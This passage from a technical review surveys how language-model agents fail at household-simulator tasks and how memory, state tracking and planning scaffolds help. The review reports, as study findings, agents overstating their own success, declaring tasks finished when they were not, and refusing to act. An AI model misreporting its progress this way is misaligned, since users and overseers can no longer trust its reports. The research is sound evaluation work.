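The HiPlan agent follows a list of *milestones*, intermediate goals that a language model adapts from solved tasks, and gets a hint before each action. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, it solved 94% of the household tasks, compared with 50% for ReAct. One remaining error was to pick up a tomato after repeatedly failing to find an apple. Li and colleagues don't count how often this happened.

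*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) includes a transcript in which an agent makes a similar mistake without any long search. The task is to put a clean cloth on a countertop.

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Go to the hand towel holder | There is a hand towel |
| Take the hand towel | The agent is now holding it |
| Go to the sink | There is a bar of soap |
| Later, try to take cloth 3 from the countertop | "Nothing happens." |

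The agent eventually found a real cloth but couldn't pick it up because it was still holding the towel.

An agent can also interpret the words of an instruction too strictly. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded 226 ALFWorld instructions in 29 ways, for example by writing "novel" where the game has "book". Success rates fell by between 21% and 52% relative to the original wording, mostly because of such synonyms. With ReAct, Qwen3-14B solved 77.5% of the tasks in which the object names stayed the same, but only 31.7% of those with synonyms.

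When Kim and colleagues gave 7-billion-parameter models the complete list of object names, the models matched nearly 80% of the synonyms correctly. During a task, though, an agent that finds a book can't determine whether it is the "novel" in the instruction or whether an object named "novel" is in an unopened drawer.

Accepting the closest match immediately made things worse. Qwen3-14B's overall success dropped from 60.1% to 34.7%, because the agent often settled on something before it had seen the right object. Kim and colleagues' own method, BINDIntent, becomes more willing to accept a match as fewer places remain. It estimates the probability $p_t$ that one unseen object would be a worse match than the best one so far. With $k_t$ unexplored places left, the best match survives with probability

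$$P_t = p_t^{\,k_t}.$$

If $p_t$ is 0.9, this gives 35% with ten places left and 81% with two. The method then replaces the word in the instruction with the game's name for the object. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose to 52.8% on tasks that used synonyms, but fell by about four points on tasks that already used the game's name.

BINDIntent would not necessarily prevent the tomato error. In the test, the requested object is always somewhere in the room under some name. If there is no apple, a method that accepts looser matches as the search goes on may well choose a tomato.

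For a known environment, a list of aliases is simpler. *EfficientSkill* (2026) gives its ALFWorld agent a short guide that maps "glass" to the game's cup and "keys" to its keychain, with an instruction to take the closest synonym on sight. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 93.6% with this guide. The agent needs to know whether two words name the same object, as "glass" and "cup" do here, or different objects, as "apple" and "tomato" do.

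Sometimes a different object would be fine. The agent in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025) suggested apples when it couldn't find lettuce for a salad. Some people would accept that substitute, but it didn't count as correct in the test. An agent in a real home should propose the substitute to the user before using it.

### Dropping the change or ticking it off too early

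A modifier such as "cool" can disappear when the agent changes its plan. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (2023) illustrates this in a worked example for its planner, with the task of putting a cool tomato in a cabinet:

1. The first plan is to take a tomato from the fridge, cool it and put it in the cabinet. There is no tomato in the fridge.
2. The second plan is to take a tomato from the dining table and put it in the cabinet. The cooling step is gone, and the goal check fails.
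3. The third plan puts the cooling step back.

The new plan corrected the location but dropped the modifier. An agent can guard against this by copying the whole checklist into each new plan.

The HiPlan agent failed differently when it had to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Cooling was an explicit milestone, but the agent moved on too early and put the tomato in the microwave warm. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging from text whether a milestone is complete. ALFWorld prints a confirmation when cooling works, so an easy partial remedy is to have the scaffold wait for that line before marking the milestone complete.

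An agent's own judgment is a poor guide to whether it has finished a task. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), four models controlled a simulated robot that had to swap a mug and a cube. DeepSeek V3.1 judged every run a success, but only 75.5% were. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4% of its runs and also greatly overestimated its success. Some runs failed because the model concluded that the task was finished before starting it, and refused to act.

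A second check of each action against the instruction can catch some of these errors. In examples from *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a verifier rejects a search for a baseball bat when the user wanted a tennis racket, and rejects switching a lamp off when the user wanted it on. The simulator would have carried out the lamp command without reporting an error.

### Taking the words too literally

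Shaji and colleagues also told their robot, "Please put all the objects away into the shelf". They meant a mug, a box and a cube. Many of the agents tried to pick up the television as well.

In the transcript, this looks like an attempt to grab the television, followed by a report that it failed. The simulator didn't let the robot lift the television, so the mistake wasted only a few steps, and three of the four models still completed the task every time. A robot strong enough to lift a television could have done serious damage.

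The agent went wrong on the checklist item for number. "All the objects" means all the objects that someone would put on a shelf, and the agent has to work out which ones those are before it starts. The prompt in *SMH-Bench* (2026), a smart-home test, tells the agent not to assume that a command covers every device of a type unless the user says "all" or something similar. That default is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped here because the user said "all".

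### Conditions that the user leaves out

*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FullHome, a test of 400 household tasks built around requests that leave conditions out. In one task, the user has a few minutes for lunch, plans to make a sandwich at the kitchen counter and "sip some water at the dining table", and wants the area ready. The agent has to infer that the table, counter and cup must be clean.

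The task requires the agent to wash a cup that the user never mentions. GPT-4o wiped the surfaces but never washed the cup, and GPT-4.1 made the same mistake. GPT-5 washed it and passed. An agent that turns only the stated words into a checklist will miss the cup.

Each task has a set of goal conditions $\mathcal{G}$, which must hold at the end, and some tasks also have process constraints $\mathcal{P}$, such as cleaning the cup before putting it on the table. If $S_T$ is the final state and $\rho$ the whole trajectory, success means

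$$S_T \models \mathcal{G} \quad\text{and, for process tasks,}\quad \rho \models \mathcal{P},$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". The tasks come from two household simulators, 300 from VirtualHome and 100 from BEHAVIOR. Li and colleagues began with 840 candidates and kept those that worked in the simulator and that human reviewers found clear.

The agent receives a description of the entire home, so unlike a ReAct agent, it doesn't have to search. However, it writes all its actions in advance, so it gets no observations that could help it correct a mistake.

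In the TaskGround method, a language model first picks out the relevant objects, then lists in order the states and placements that the request implies. Fixed rules add common missing steps, such as closing a dishwasher before starting it, and a program turns the list into actions. The table shows success rates in percent, first when the model writes the actions directly and then with TaskGround.

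| Model | VirtualHome, goal | VirtualHome, process | BEHAVIOR, goal | BEHAVIOR, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 → 49.0 | 5.0 → 37.0 | 32.3 → 52.3 | 23.3 → 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 → 57.0 | 4.0 → 34.0 | 32.3 → 64.6 | 17.1 → 45.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 → 48.5 | 2.0 → 19.0 | 9.2 → 38.5 | 5.7 → 37.1 |
| GPT-5 | 45.5 → 73.5 | 26.0 → 46.0 | 46.2 → 64.6 | 31.4 → 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5 → 63.0 | 15.0 → 36.0 | 27.7 → 47.7 | 25.7 → 42.9 |
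| MiMo-V2-Flash | 5.0 → 43.5 | 1.0 → 23.0 | 10.8 → 43.1 | 11.4 → 40.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 → 37.0 | 1.0 → 19.0 | 0.0 → 29.2 | 5.7 → 34.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 → 47.5 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 1.5 → 43.1 | 14.3 → 40.0 |

Some of this gain comes from TaskGround's program, which prevents certain errors regardless of how well the model understands the request. In a task to bring bread to the couch, for example, GPT-4o wrote placeholders instead of object numbers, and GPT-4.1 tried to grab the bread without first opening the freezer.

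A better measure of understanding is the share of hidden conditions that each method recovered. On VirtualHome's goal tasks, GPT-5 recovered 77.9% without TaskGround and 91.2% with it, while Qwen3.5-9B rose from 18.0% to 79.3%. On process tasks, even GPT-5 with TaskGround recovered only 67.2%. When Qwen3.5-9B was shown just the relevant objects but still had to write the actions itself, it recovered only 43.8% on goal tasks.

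The fixed rules may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they encode routines such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it, and Li and colleagues drew on the same kind of routine when they wrote the process tasks. The rules don't use the answers, but a household with other habits would need other rules. Unstated conditions are also partly a matter of opinion. In the lunch task, many people would expect to find the cup on the dining table, but the hidden conditions don't require this.

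### Conditions that the agent could have discovered

A FullHome agent has the whole scene in its prompt, but more often an agent has to look around to find out what is there. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested this in *Implicit Intelligence* with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone, which has the same kind of hidden state as a household.

The agent gets a simple request and a list of apps and settings, but not their current values. To learn a value, it has to call an action that reads it. A wrong action still succeeds without any warning, and the failure appears only when a grader checks the final state and the actions taken.

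In one scenario, a user wanted help with captions during a lecture. The audio was playing on an Apple TV, which had its own caption settings. Most agents didn't check where the audio was playing and turned on captions on the phone instead. Gemini 3 Flash checked first and got it right.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios, followed by GPT-5 with 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 39.5%. The weakest, Gemma 3n E4B, did so in 4.9%. These rates are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so they don't show how often an agent would fail on ordinary requests.

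To find out why agents failed, they examined 156 partly successful runs in which the missing information was available. They report how often agents failed to look for particular patterns, but give no overall rate:

- In 73% of the scenarios that involved sending media to another device, agents didn't check where it was playing.
- When archiving old documents, 68% of agents didn't check the review status, so they also archived files that were waiting for legal review.
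- In 71% of the scenarios about making media accessible, agents skipped an available preview that would have shown whether the change worked.

Allowing more reasoning before each action hardly helped, changing the pass rate by between −3.4 and +1.5 points across six models. This makes sense if the problem is a missing fact, since an agent can't work out which screen is playing the lecture by reasoning alone.

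However, an agent may not use what it finds. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted ready-made solutions in several test environments. In over 90% of attempts in one environment, agents saw a command described as returning the complete solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. Reluctance to cheat may explain some of this, but a scaffold should still make the agent compare each new finding with its checklist.

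### When to inspect and when to ask

Some conditions missing from an instruction are facts about the environment, and others are known only to the user. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) makes this distinction for robots and notes that a robot can't learn a missing preference by looking again.

| What the agent doesn't know | Who or what can settle it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
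| Whether the cup is clean | The cup | Inspect |
| Which device is playing the lecture | The phone's settings | Inspect |
| Where the cups were before the party | The user, or a record from before the party | Ask, if there is no record |
| Which of two juices is the new one | The user | Ask |
| Whether apples can replace lettuce | The user | Ask |

*OntoPlan* (2026) tested a robot planner on ten ambiguous requests, including the ones about the cups and the juice. When the robot had to return the coffee cups to their original place, it asked the user a question. It failed when it got a fixed automatic reply and succeeded when a real user told it which kitchen the cups came from. It brought the right juice with either kind of reply, so a guess can also work.

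It is usually best for the agent to inspect its surroundings before asking the user a question. Looking takes a few steps but doesn't bother anyone, and it makes any remaining question more specific. "The orange one in the kitchen or the green one in the bathroom?" is easier to answer than "Which juice?" *AURA* (2026) estimates the gap between the literal request and the likely need, and uses that estimate to decide how much to inspect.

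Systems differ in when they ask the user for clarification. *CIRRA* (2026) asks, with a list of options, whenever an action or location is missing, instead of guessing. The SMH-Bench prompt instructs the agent to act if the context leaves only one interpretation and to ask a single question if several remain. The second rule interrupts the user less but relies on the agent to notice the ambiguity. An agent should also tell the user when it can't carry out a request as stated. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) includes requests to find a mug that isn't there and to open a window that is already open. In ALFWorld, the agent would have to check the closed cupboards before saying there is no mug.

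The standard ALFWorld game has no user for the agent to question. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) adds one, played by a language model that knows the full goal and answers up to eight questions per task. The agent's instruction leaves out the destination, the change to make to an object, or the number of objects. Gemma 4 26B, prompted to ask for missing information instead of guessing, solved 67.9% of the 134 test tasks. A model with only 5 million parameters, trained on Gemma's successful runs and then by trial and error, solved 74.4%. Sorokin and colleagues did not measure whether the smaller model's questions were about the missing information.

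## Keeping track of objects, places and progress

Once an agent knows what to look for, it has to find it and remember what it has already done. A ReAct agent's only memory is the transcript, which contains every observation but doesn't show which ones are still true.

### Why a transcript is not a state

The game engine replaces a fact when it changes, but a transcript only grows. Suppose an agent has to put two mugs on a desk and has taken six actions:

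| Step | What the observation reports | What is true after step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drawer 1 is closed | Drawer 1 is open |
| 2 | Drawer 1 is open and holds a pen | Still true |
| 3 | Countertop 2 holds mug 1 and mug 2 | Only mug 2 is there |
| 4 | The agent has picked up mug 1 | The agent is holding nothing |
| 5 | Desk 1 is empty | Mug 1 is on it |
| 6 | The agent has put mug 1 on desk 1 | Still true |

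Four of the six observations are already out of date, but nothing in the transcript marks them as outdated. The agent has to combine steps 3 and 4 to find the other mug, and steps 4 and 6 to know that its hands are free. None of the observations includes the fact that one mug is still missing from the desk. After 40 steps, the relevant lines can be thousands of words apart.

Repeating more of the history doesn't solve this. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of memory in several simulated environments, including one where the agent is a food courier. One kind replayed past steps in full, including the instructions and the map each time. With four minutes left on an order, an agent with this memory set off for a restaurant 3.7 minutes away and overlooked the ride to the customer, which would take about as long. Agents using the same planning method earned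 an average of $17.43 an hour with a memory that condensed past steps into short notes, compared with $6.18 with full replay.

### How an agent loses track

In one ALFWorld run that Kim and colleagues describe in *ReflAct*, an agent looking for a soap bar took a soap bottle from cabinet 1, put it back, and then decided to look for the soap bar in cabinet 1. It got stuck in a loop and failed.

Another of their agents had to boil lead in ScienceWorld, the simulation of school science experiments. It saw a cup of lead on a table in the workshop, wrote "Now that I have lead", and left for the foundry without picking up the cup.

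Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had to put two pillows on a sofa. After delivering the first, the agent mistook it for the second and kept picking it up and putting it down.

| What the agent lost track of | Example | Sign in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Where it has looked | It returns to cabinet 1 for the soap bar | It revisits a place where nothing can have changed |
| Where it saw an object | It opens drawers to find mug 2 | An earlier observation already gives the object's location |
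| What it is holding | It leaves for the foundry without the lead | There is no successful "take" since the last "put" |
| What it has finished | It picks up the delivered pillow | It moves an object that already met the goal |

A program can check for all of these signs using only the commands and replies. The agent's thoughts are less reliable evidence, because they usually sound just as certain when the agent has lost track.

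Chen and colleagues attribute 43.8% of the failures in ALFRED, the visual benchmark that ALFWorld is based on, to agents misreading their own history, and another 10.4% to missing history. They used only seven ALFRED tasks, and their agents worked from camera images, so the shares could be quite different in ALFWorld's text game.

Some agents fail to find an object because they never looked in the right place, and a better memory would not fix this. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) concludes that insufficient exploration limits what agents know about their environment more than poor recall does.

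### What repeated searches cost

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of 20 closed receptacles. Each visit takes two actions, one to go there and one to open it, so a budget of 30 steps allows 15 visits. An agent that never repeats a visit finds the object with probability

$$\frac{15}{20} = 75\%.$$

An agent that forgets where it has been and picks a receptacle at random each time finds it with probability

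$$1 - \left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{15} \approx 54\%.$$

An agent that forgets where it has looked searches only 10.7 different receptacles on average in 15 visits. It needs 90 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the object, while an agent that remembers needs 36. An agent that keeps circling between the same three cabinets has only a 15% chance, no matter how many steps it takes.

These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents search the most likely places first and returning to an open cabinet takes one action instead of two. The figures also exclude the steps for carrying the object to its destination.

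An agent sometimes has good reason to return to a place. It may need to open a cabinet it earlier walked past, or fetch the second of two mugs it saw on a countertop. Anyone counting repeated visits therefore needs a rule for deciding which ones were useless.

### How to measure a bad search

*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) classifies a failed ALFWorld run as redundant exploration if the agent makes at least eight redundant trips or examines the same object at least five times. These thresholds identify the worst cases but miss moderate ones. The forgetful agent in the example above wastes about four of its 15 visits, well below the threshold of eight, yet its chance of success is 21 percentage points lower.

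*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) labels individual actions instead. It counts an action as repeated only if the agent has done it before and got the same result. Reopening a fridge after putting something in it would not count, because the contents have changed.

*Clearing the Fog* (2026) classifies exploration as effective or wasted based on how well the agent did on the task. This measure favors agents that search with a purpose, but it also depends on everything the agent does after searching. If an agent searches well and then forgets to heat the potato it found, its search looks wasted.

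*Look Before You Leap* (2026) avoids this by giving the agent no task. The agent has 100 steps to look around, and its score is the share of predefined places, objects and states that it discovers. This measures whether an agent can explore without a task, and it may explore differently when it is searching for something specific, such as a mug.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measure in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. Their agent moves through a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold subtasks that the agent can complete only after completing others elsewhere. The subtasks have symbols instead of names, so the agent can't rely on common sense, such as knowing that lettuce is usually in the fridge.

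At every step, a program identifies the useful destinations, which are the unvisited cells next to visited ones and the known cells where the agent could now complete a subtask. Once the agent can complete the final goal, the only useful destination is the cell where it can do so. A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful destination counts as an error.

This rule alone would miss an agent that wanders back and forth between two destinations, since every move brings it closer to one of them. The program therefore also tracks the agent's path since it last made progress, meaning since it last entered a new cell or completed a subtask. If $V$ is the set of cells on this path, $E$ the set of connections between them that the agent has used, and $m$ the number of times it has used each one, the *stale score* is

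$$S_t = \underbrace{|E| - |V| + 1}_{\text{closed loops}} + \sum_{e \in E} \max(m(e)-2,\,0) + \sum_{v \in V} \max(m(v)-2,\,0).$$

When there are several useful destinations, a move is also an error if it makes no progress and raises this score. An agent can cross the same connection twice without raising the score, because it has to walk into a dead end and back out, but a third crossing raises it.

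An error counts as an *exploration error* if the agent needed to find something new, and as an *exploitation error* if it needed to act on something it already knew. The error counts as both if either exploring or exploiting would have been reasonable.

Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained 94.7% of the variation in success rates, while the exploitation error rate explained 0.6%. This is partly due to the design, because an agent can't complete a subtask it hasn't found. The strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded every time with a ReAct-style prompt, so some models can keep track of a space like this from the transcript alone.

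The distance rule doesn't directly apply to ALFWorld, where a single "go to" command reaches any place in the room. An evaluator could still keep a list of places the agent hasn't searched and flag each trip that neither shortens the list nor advances the task.

### ReflAct: a thought about the present

Kim and colleagues argue that ReAct agents lose track partly because their thoughts usually name the next action. If a thought rests on a false belief about the current situation, the action will be wrong too.

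They first measured how strongly a thought influences the next command. The *entropy* of the agent's policy $\pi$, its probabilities for the next command,

$$H_t = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid c_t)\,\log \pi(a \mid c_t),$$

is high when the model is undecided and zero when it is certain of one command.

In one test, the agent had to heat an apple and had just opened the microwave. When the transcript contained no thought, the model gave the highest probability to the "heat" command but also some to putting the apple down or going elsewhere. Adding a correct thought to the same transcript concentrated the probability on suitable commands, while adding a false one shifted it to unsuitable commands.

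When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, writes a thought first, its choice of command is almost settled before it writes the command. Over all 134 household tasks, thoughts reduced the mean entropy of that choice from 1.23 to 0.30. If the logarithm is natural, this is like going from an even choice between 3.4 commands to one between 1.3.

This makes a correct thought very useful and a false one harmful. If the agent really had the lead, going to the foundry would be a sensible next step. Kim and colleagues found that both GPT-4o and the small Llama model solved some tasks only with thoughts and others only without them.

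ReflAct keeps ReAct's loop but changes the instruction. The model has to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before it acts, instead of planning ahead. The example given to the model changes too. In ReAct's version, the agent notes that it has found a spray bottle and must take it next, while in ReflAct's it notes that it is at cabinet 2 and has found a spray bottle, which brings it closer to putting one on the toilet.

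| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |

With ReflAct, the smallest model more than doubled its ReAct score, while Llama 3.1 70B solved only three more tasks than with ReAct. For both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, whenever the ReflAct agent failed a task, at least one other agent failed it too.

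To find out why ReflAct outperformed ReAct, Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B state only its situation, its goal or both before each command. These variants solved between 20.9% and 29.9% of the tasks, no real improvement on ReAct. When the model stated both and added a thought about its next action, it solved 39.6%, still far below the 60.5% it solved with ReflAct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent has to connect its situation to the goal, for example by noting that a closed cabinet might contain the spray bottle it needs.

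However, the exemplars also differ in how often the agent thinks. The printed ReAct exemplar has three thoughts for six commands, while the ReflAct exemplar has a reflection before every command, so some of ReflAct's gain could come from thinking more often. Agents that only state their situation do poorly, which suggests that frequent writing is not enough by itself, but an experiment with equally frequent ReAct thoughts would be a better test.

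A written location can also help an agent recover from a mistake. One ReflAct agent noted that it was at countertop 2 with a lettuce, then tried to cool the lettuce with the fridge. When nothing happened, it noted its location again in its next reflection and concluded that it had to go to the fridge first. It did so, and the command worked.

### StateAct: a fixed line for the goal and the state

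A reflection is free text, so the agent can leave out an important fact. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) instead has the agent fill in a short form at every turn. In a household task, the agent writes the goal, its current location and what it is carrying, followed by an optional thought and a command. In a shopping task, it writes the current page and the options it has selected.

StateAct raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 63.7% to 77.0% with GPT-3.5, from 68.2% to 71.9% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 72.6% to 83.7% with Mixtral-8x22B, a large open model.

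The average length of runs with GPT-3.5 also fell, from 31.5 steps to 19.1. Removing the state from the form raised the average to 22.5, and removing the goal raised it to 20.1. These averages appear to include failed runs, which tend to be long, so the differences in length partly reflect differences in success rate.

Rozanov and Rei also tested each part of the form on five open models. The table shows average success rates.

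| What the agent writes before the command | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 19% |
| Thought (ReAct) | 58% | 26% |
| State | 51% | 31% |
| State and thought | 58% | 18% |
| Goal | 63% | 24% |
| Goal and thought | 65% | 18% |
| Goal and state | 56% | 29% |
| Goal, state and thought | 66% | 28% |

In ALFWorld, repeating the goal helped, but the state line made almost no difference. Adding the state to a ReAct thought left the average at 58%. In WebShop, the agent did best with the state line and no thoughts. This may be because it has to remember which options it has clicked while reading pages full of other text.

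Even the benefit of the goal is less general than the average suggests. One of the five models, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 10% with ReAct, 31% without thoughts and 46% with the full StateAct form. Across the other four models, ReAct averages 70% and StateAct 71%. The form may therefore have mainly helped the one model that did poorly with the ReAct prompt and made little difference to the others.

The form also doesn't always include the places the agent has already visited. One example in the paper has a line for them, but the full prompt printed for heating tasks has lines only for the agent's location and what it is carrying, so an agent could fill in both correctly and still open the same drawer twice.

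Rozanov and Rei checked the agent's entries with a program that works out the true state from the commands and replies. If the game accepts "go to fridge 1", for example, the program sets the location to fridge 1. The agent's entries were correct 88% of the time, so a run of 19 steps would contain about two wrong ones. Since a simple program can work out the location and inventory well enough to check the agent's entries, its answer could also be put in the prompt.

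### Records kept by the scaffold

In *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a program does some of this tracking. Whenever the agent sees a movable object, the program adds the object's location to a shared record. The agent can then look it up with the command "recall location of", followed by the object, instead of searching again.

The ReAcTree paper tested this on WAH-NL, a set of 100 household tasks that often span several rooms, such as bringing wine and juice to a coffee table. With Qwen2.5-72B, ReAcTree completed 61% of the tasks, compared with 31% for a ReAct agent that had the same record.

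Both agents had the record, so it can't be the cause of this gap. ReAcTree also splits a task into subgoals and gives each one to a separate agent with its own context. These agents form a tree, which can try another subgoal if one fails. The success rates below show the effects of the tree and the record separately. All the agents also received examples from earlier successful runs.

| Model | ReAct | ReAct with record | Tree | Tree with record |
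|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26% | 31% | 48% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30% | 33% | 32% | 58% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 33% | 33% | 49% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 13% | 18% | 37% |

For a plain ReAct agent, the record adds at most five points in these rows, a gain that could be due to chance with only 100 tasks. For Qwen2.5-72B, the tree alone adds 22 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, neither the tree nor the record adds much alone, but together they add 28 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, benefits from the tree but not from the record.

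The record helps the tree more, plausibly because it restores information lost when the task is split between agents. Without the record, the agent that looks for the juice can't see what the agent that looked for the wine found in the fridge. A ReAct agent already has all its observations in one transcript, even if they are hard to use.

The record lists only objects, so it has no entry for a cupboard that the agent found empty. Of 39 failures by the Qwen2.5-72B tree with the record, 13 were search failures, the largest group. They included incomplete searches, loops within one room and unnecessary return visits. A record of known objects also gives an agent no reason to try another room. In the wine and juice task, the ReAct agent with the record never left the kitchen, although the wine was in a bedroom.

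Park and colleagues tested a fuller record in their grid. The record lists the visited and unvisited cells, the completed subtasks, and the subtasks the agent has found but not yet completed.

| Model | Success without the record | Success with the record | Exploration error without | Exploration error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 92.6% | 0.297 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 88.9% | 0.172 | 0.030 |

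The record contains only facts the agent has already observed, so the gain comes from organizing them. The gain is much larger than the one ReAct agents get from ReAcTree's record, perhaps because this record includes where the agent hasn't been. The environments are very different, though. A grid of unnamed cells is hard to remember, while an agent in a kitchen can use common sense to decide where to look.

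### When a record goes stale

A record is useful only as long as it matches the environment. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one agent had to cool some bread and put it on a countertop. It used a *dynamic cheatsheet*, a memory that collects general rules and tips. The agent put the bread in the fridge, but its memory didn't reflect the change. It lost track of the bread and declared the task complete while the bread was still in the fridge.

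Another agent had a database that recorded each change. Its memory showed that the bread was cold and in the fridge, so it took the bread out and carried it to the countertop.

A memory designed for advice, including lessons from earlier attempts, doesn't necessarily track changing facts. Tips such as "use the fridge to cool food" remain true throughout a task, while "the bread is on the table" can become false with the next command. But better tracking doesn't guarantee more success: with the same reasoning method, agents solved two of the seven ALFRED tasks whether their memory stored advice or tracked changing facts.

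A wrong entry can do more harm than a missing one. If no entry gives the location of the mug, the agent will probably look for it. If an entry wrongly places the mug in the agent's hand, the agent will try to put it down, fail, and possibly repeat the command. When the model writes the state itself, its earlier entries are in the context, so it can easily copy a mistake into new ones.

A state description can also mislead an agent if it isn't based on the agent's own observations, which are a better guide to the room it is in. When Kim and colleagues replaced a small Llama agent's thoughts with descriptions from a separate model, trained to supply knowledge from similar past situations, the agent did worse.

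### Choosing what to record

The evidence favors keeping an explicit state when the model is weak, the search covers many places, or several agents share a task. A strong model in a single room may gain little, as with Llama 3.1 70B and ReflAct. Checking transcripts for the signs in the table above is worthwhile before adding a record, because an agent that rarely repeats a search won't benefit much from a list of searched places.

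For ALFWorld, a program can keep most of the state without asking the model:

| Fact | When the program should update it |
|---|---|
| Location | The game accepts a "go to" command |
| Object in hand | The game confirms "take" or "put" |
| Places searched | The agent has seen the contents, not just a closed door |
| Last known place of each object | The agent sees it, moves it, or finds it missing |
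| Completed changes, such as cooling | The game prints the confirmation |

The program should wait for the game's reply before it changes an entry. If it updated the location as soon as the agent wrote "go to fridge 1", a rejected command would leave a false location in the record. The model still has to interpret the record for the task, such as deciding whether a soap bottle will do when the user asked for a soap bar.

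In a home where other people move things, each entry should also include when the agent last saw the object, and the agent should treat the location in an old entry as a good place to start looking.

The layout of the record needs testing too. When Rozanov and Rei put the same StateAct information into JSON, a standard data format with braces and quotation marks, GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 77.0% to 58.5%, which was lower than its score with ReAct. Newer models may handle JSON better, but a builder can easily test both layouts on the same tasks.

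## Inferring preconditions and putting steps in order

An agent can correctly identify the user's goal and locate every object, and still fail because it does things in the wrong order. For example, it can't heat an egg that it isn't holding. Since ALFWorld gives no reason when a command fails, the agent has to work out the preconditions of each step, preferably before it acts.

### What precedence means

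Subgoal A *precedes* subgoal B if no action can complete B while A is false. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, write this as $\psi_i \prec \psi_j$. It means that for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\psi_i(s) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(\psi_j(s') = 1 \,\big|\, s, a\big) = 0,$$

where $s'$ is the next state and each $\psi$ is a subgoal that is either true (1) or false (0) in a given state. As long as $\psi_i$ is false, no action has any chance of making $\psi_j$ true at the next step. For example, $\psi_i$ could be "the agent is holding the egg" and $\psi_j$ "the egg is hot". The definition only makes sense for the step at which $\psi_j$ becomes true. The egg stays hot after the agent puts it down, so the agent has to hold it to heat it, but not to keep it hot.

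Instructions rarely mention these dependencies because people describe the result they want. Someone who asks for a hot egg on the table assumes that the listener knows how to heat one. Some preconditions are rules of the environment that the person may not know, such as ALFWorld's limit of one object in the hand. Others depend on the current state. An agent needs to open the fridge only if it is closed, so a fixed recipe would either include a useless step in some kitchens or omit a necessary one in others.

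### A hot egg on the dining table

Take the task "put a hot egg on the dining table". These are the dependencies, with each arrow pointing from a condition to what it makes possible:

```
at the egg ────> holding the egg ──┐
                                   ├──> egg is hot ──┐
at the microwave ──────────────────┘                 ├──> hot egg on the table
at the table, holding the egg ───────────────────────┘
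```

The instruction mentions only the two conditions on the right. The diagram doesn't show that an agent can undo a condition it has already met. If the agent goes to the microwave before it has the egg, it must leave again to fetch the egg. If it puts the egg on the table too early, it is no longer holding the egg and can't heat it.

Suppose the agent knows that the egg is on countertop 1 and is standing somewhere else.

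| Command | Heating first | Placing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to the countertop | go to the countertop |
| 2 | take the egg | take the egg |
| 3 | go to the microwave | go to the table |
| 4 | heat the egg | put the cold egg on the table |
| 5 | go to the table | take the egg again |
| 6 | put the egg on the table | go to the microwave |
| 7 | | heat the egg |
| 8 | | go to the table |
| 9 | | put the egg on the table |

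Placing the egg first adds three commands: one to put the egg down, one to pick it up again and one for the extra trip. If the agent walks to the microwave without picking up the egg, it wastes another three commands and needs 12 in total.

Even 12 commands fit easily within a limit of 50. Doing steps in the wrong order therefore wastes few commands if the agent notices what went wrong, but many if it responds to a failed "heat" command by trying another microwave or rewording the command. For this reason, Liu and colleagues argue that the main difficulty of long tasks is recovering from a missing prerequisite, not the number of steps.

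### The Verify-Backtrack Loop

A ReAct agent can write "I need to pick up the egg first" in a thought, but nothing in the scaffold makes it act on that thought or return to the original goal afterwards. Liu and colleagues, who published their method in October 2026, add a *goal stack*, a list in which the instruction is at the bottom and the goal the agent is currently working on is at the top. The method needs no training and works as follows:

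1. The scaffold puts the instruction on the empty stack.
2. The model checks the top goal by answering two questions. Does this goal serve the task? Can the agent do it now? If the agent can't, the model names one missing prerequisite.
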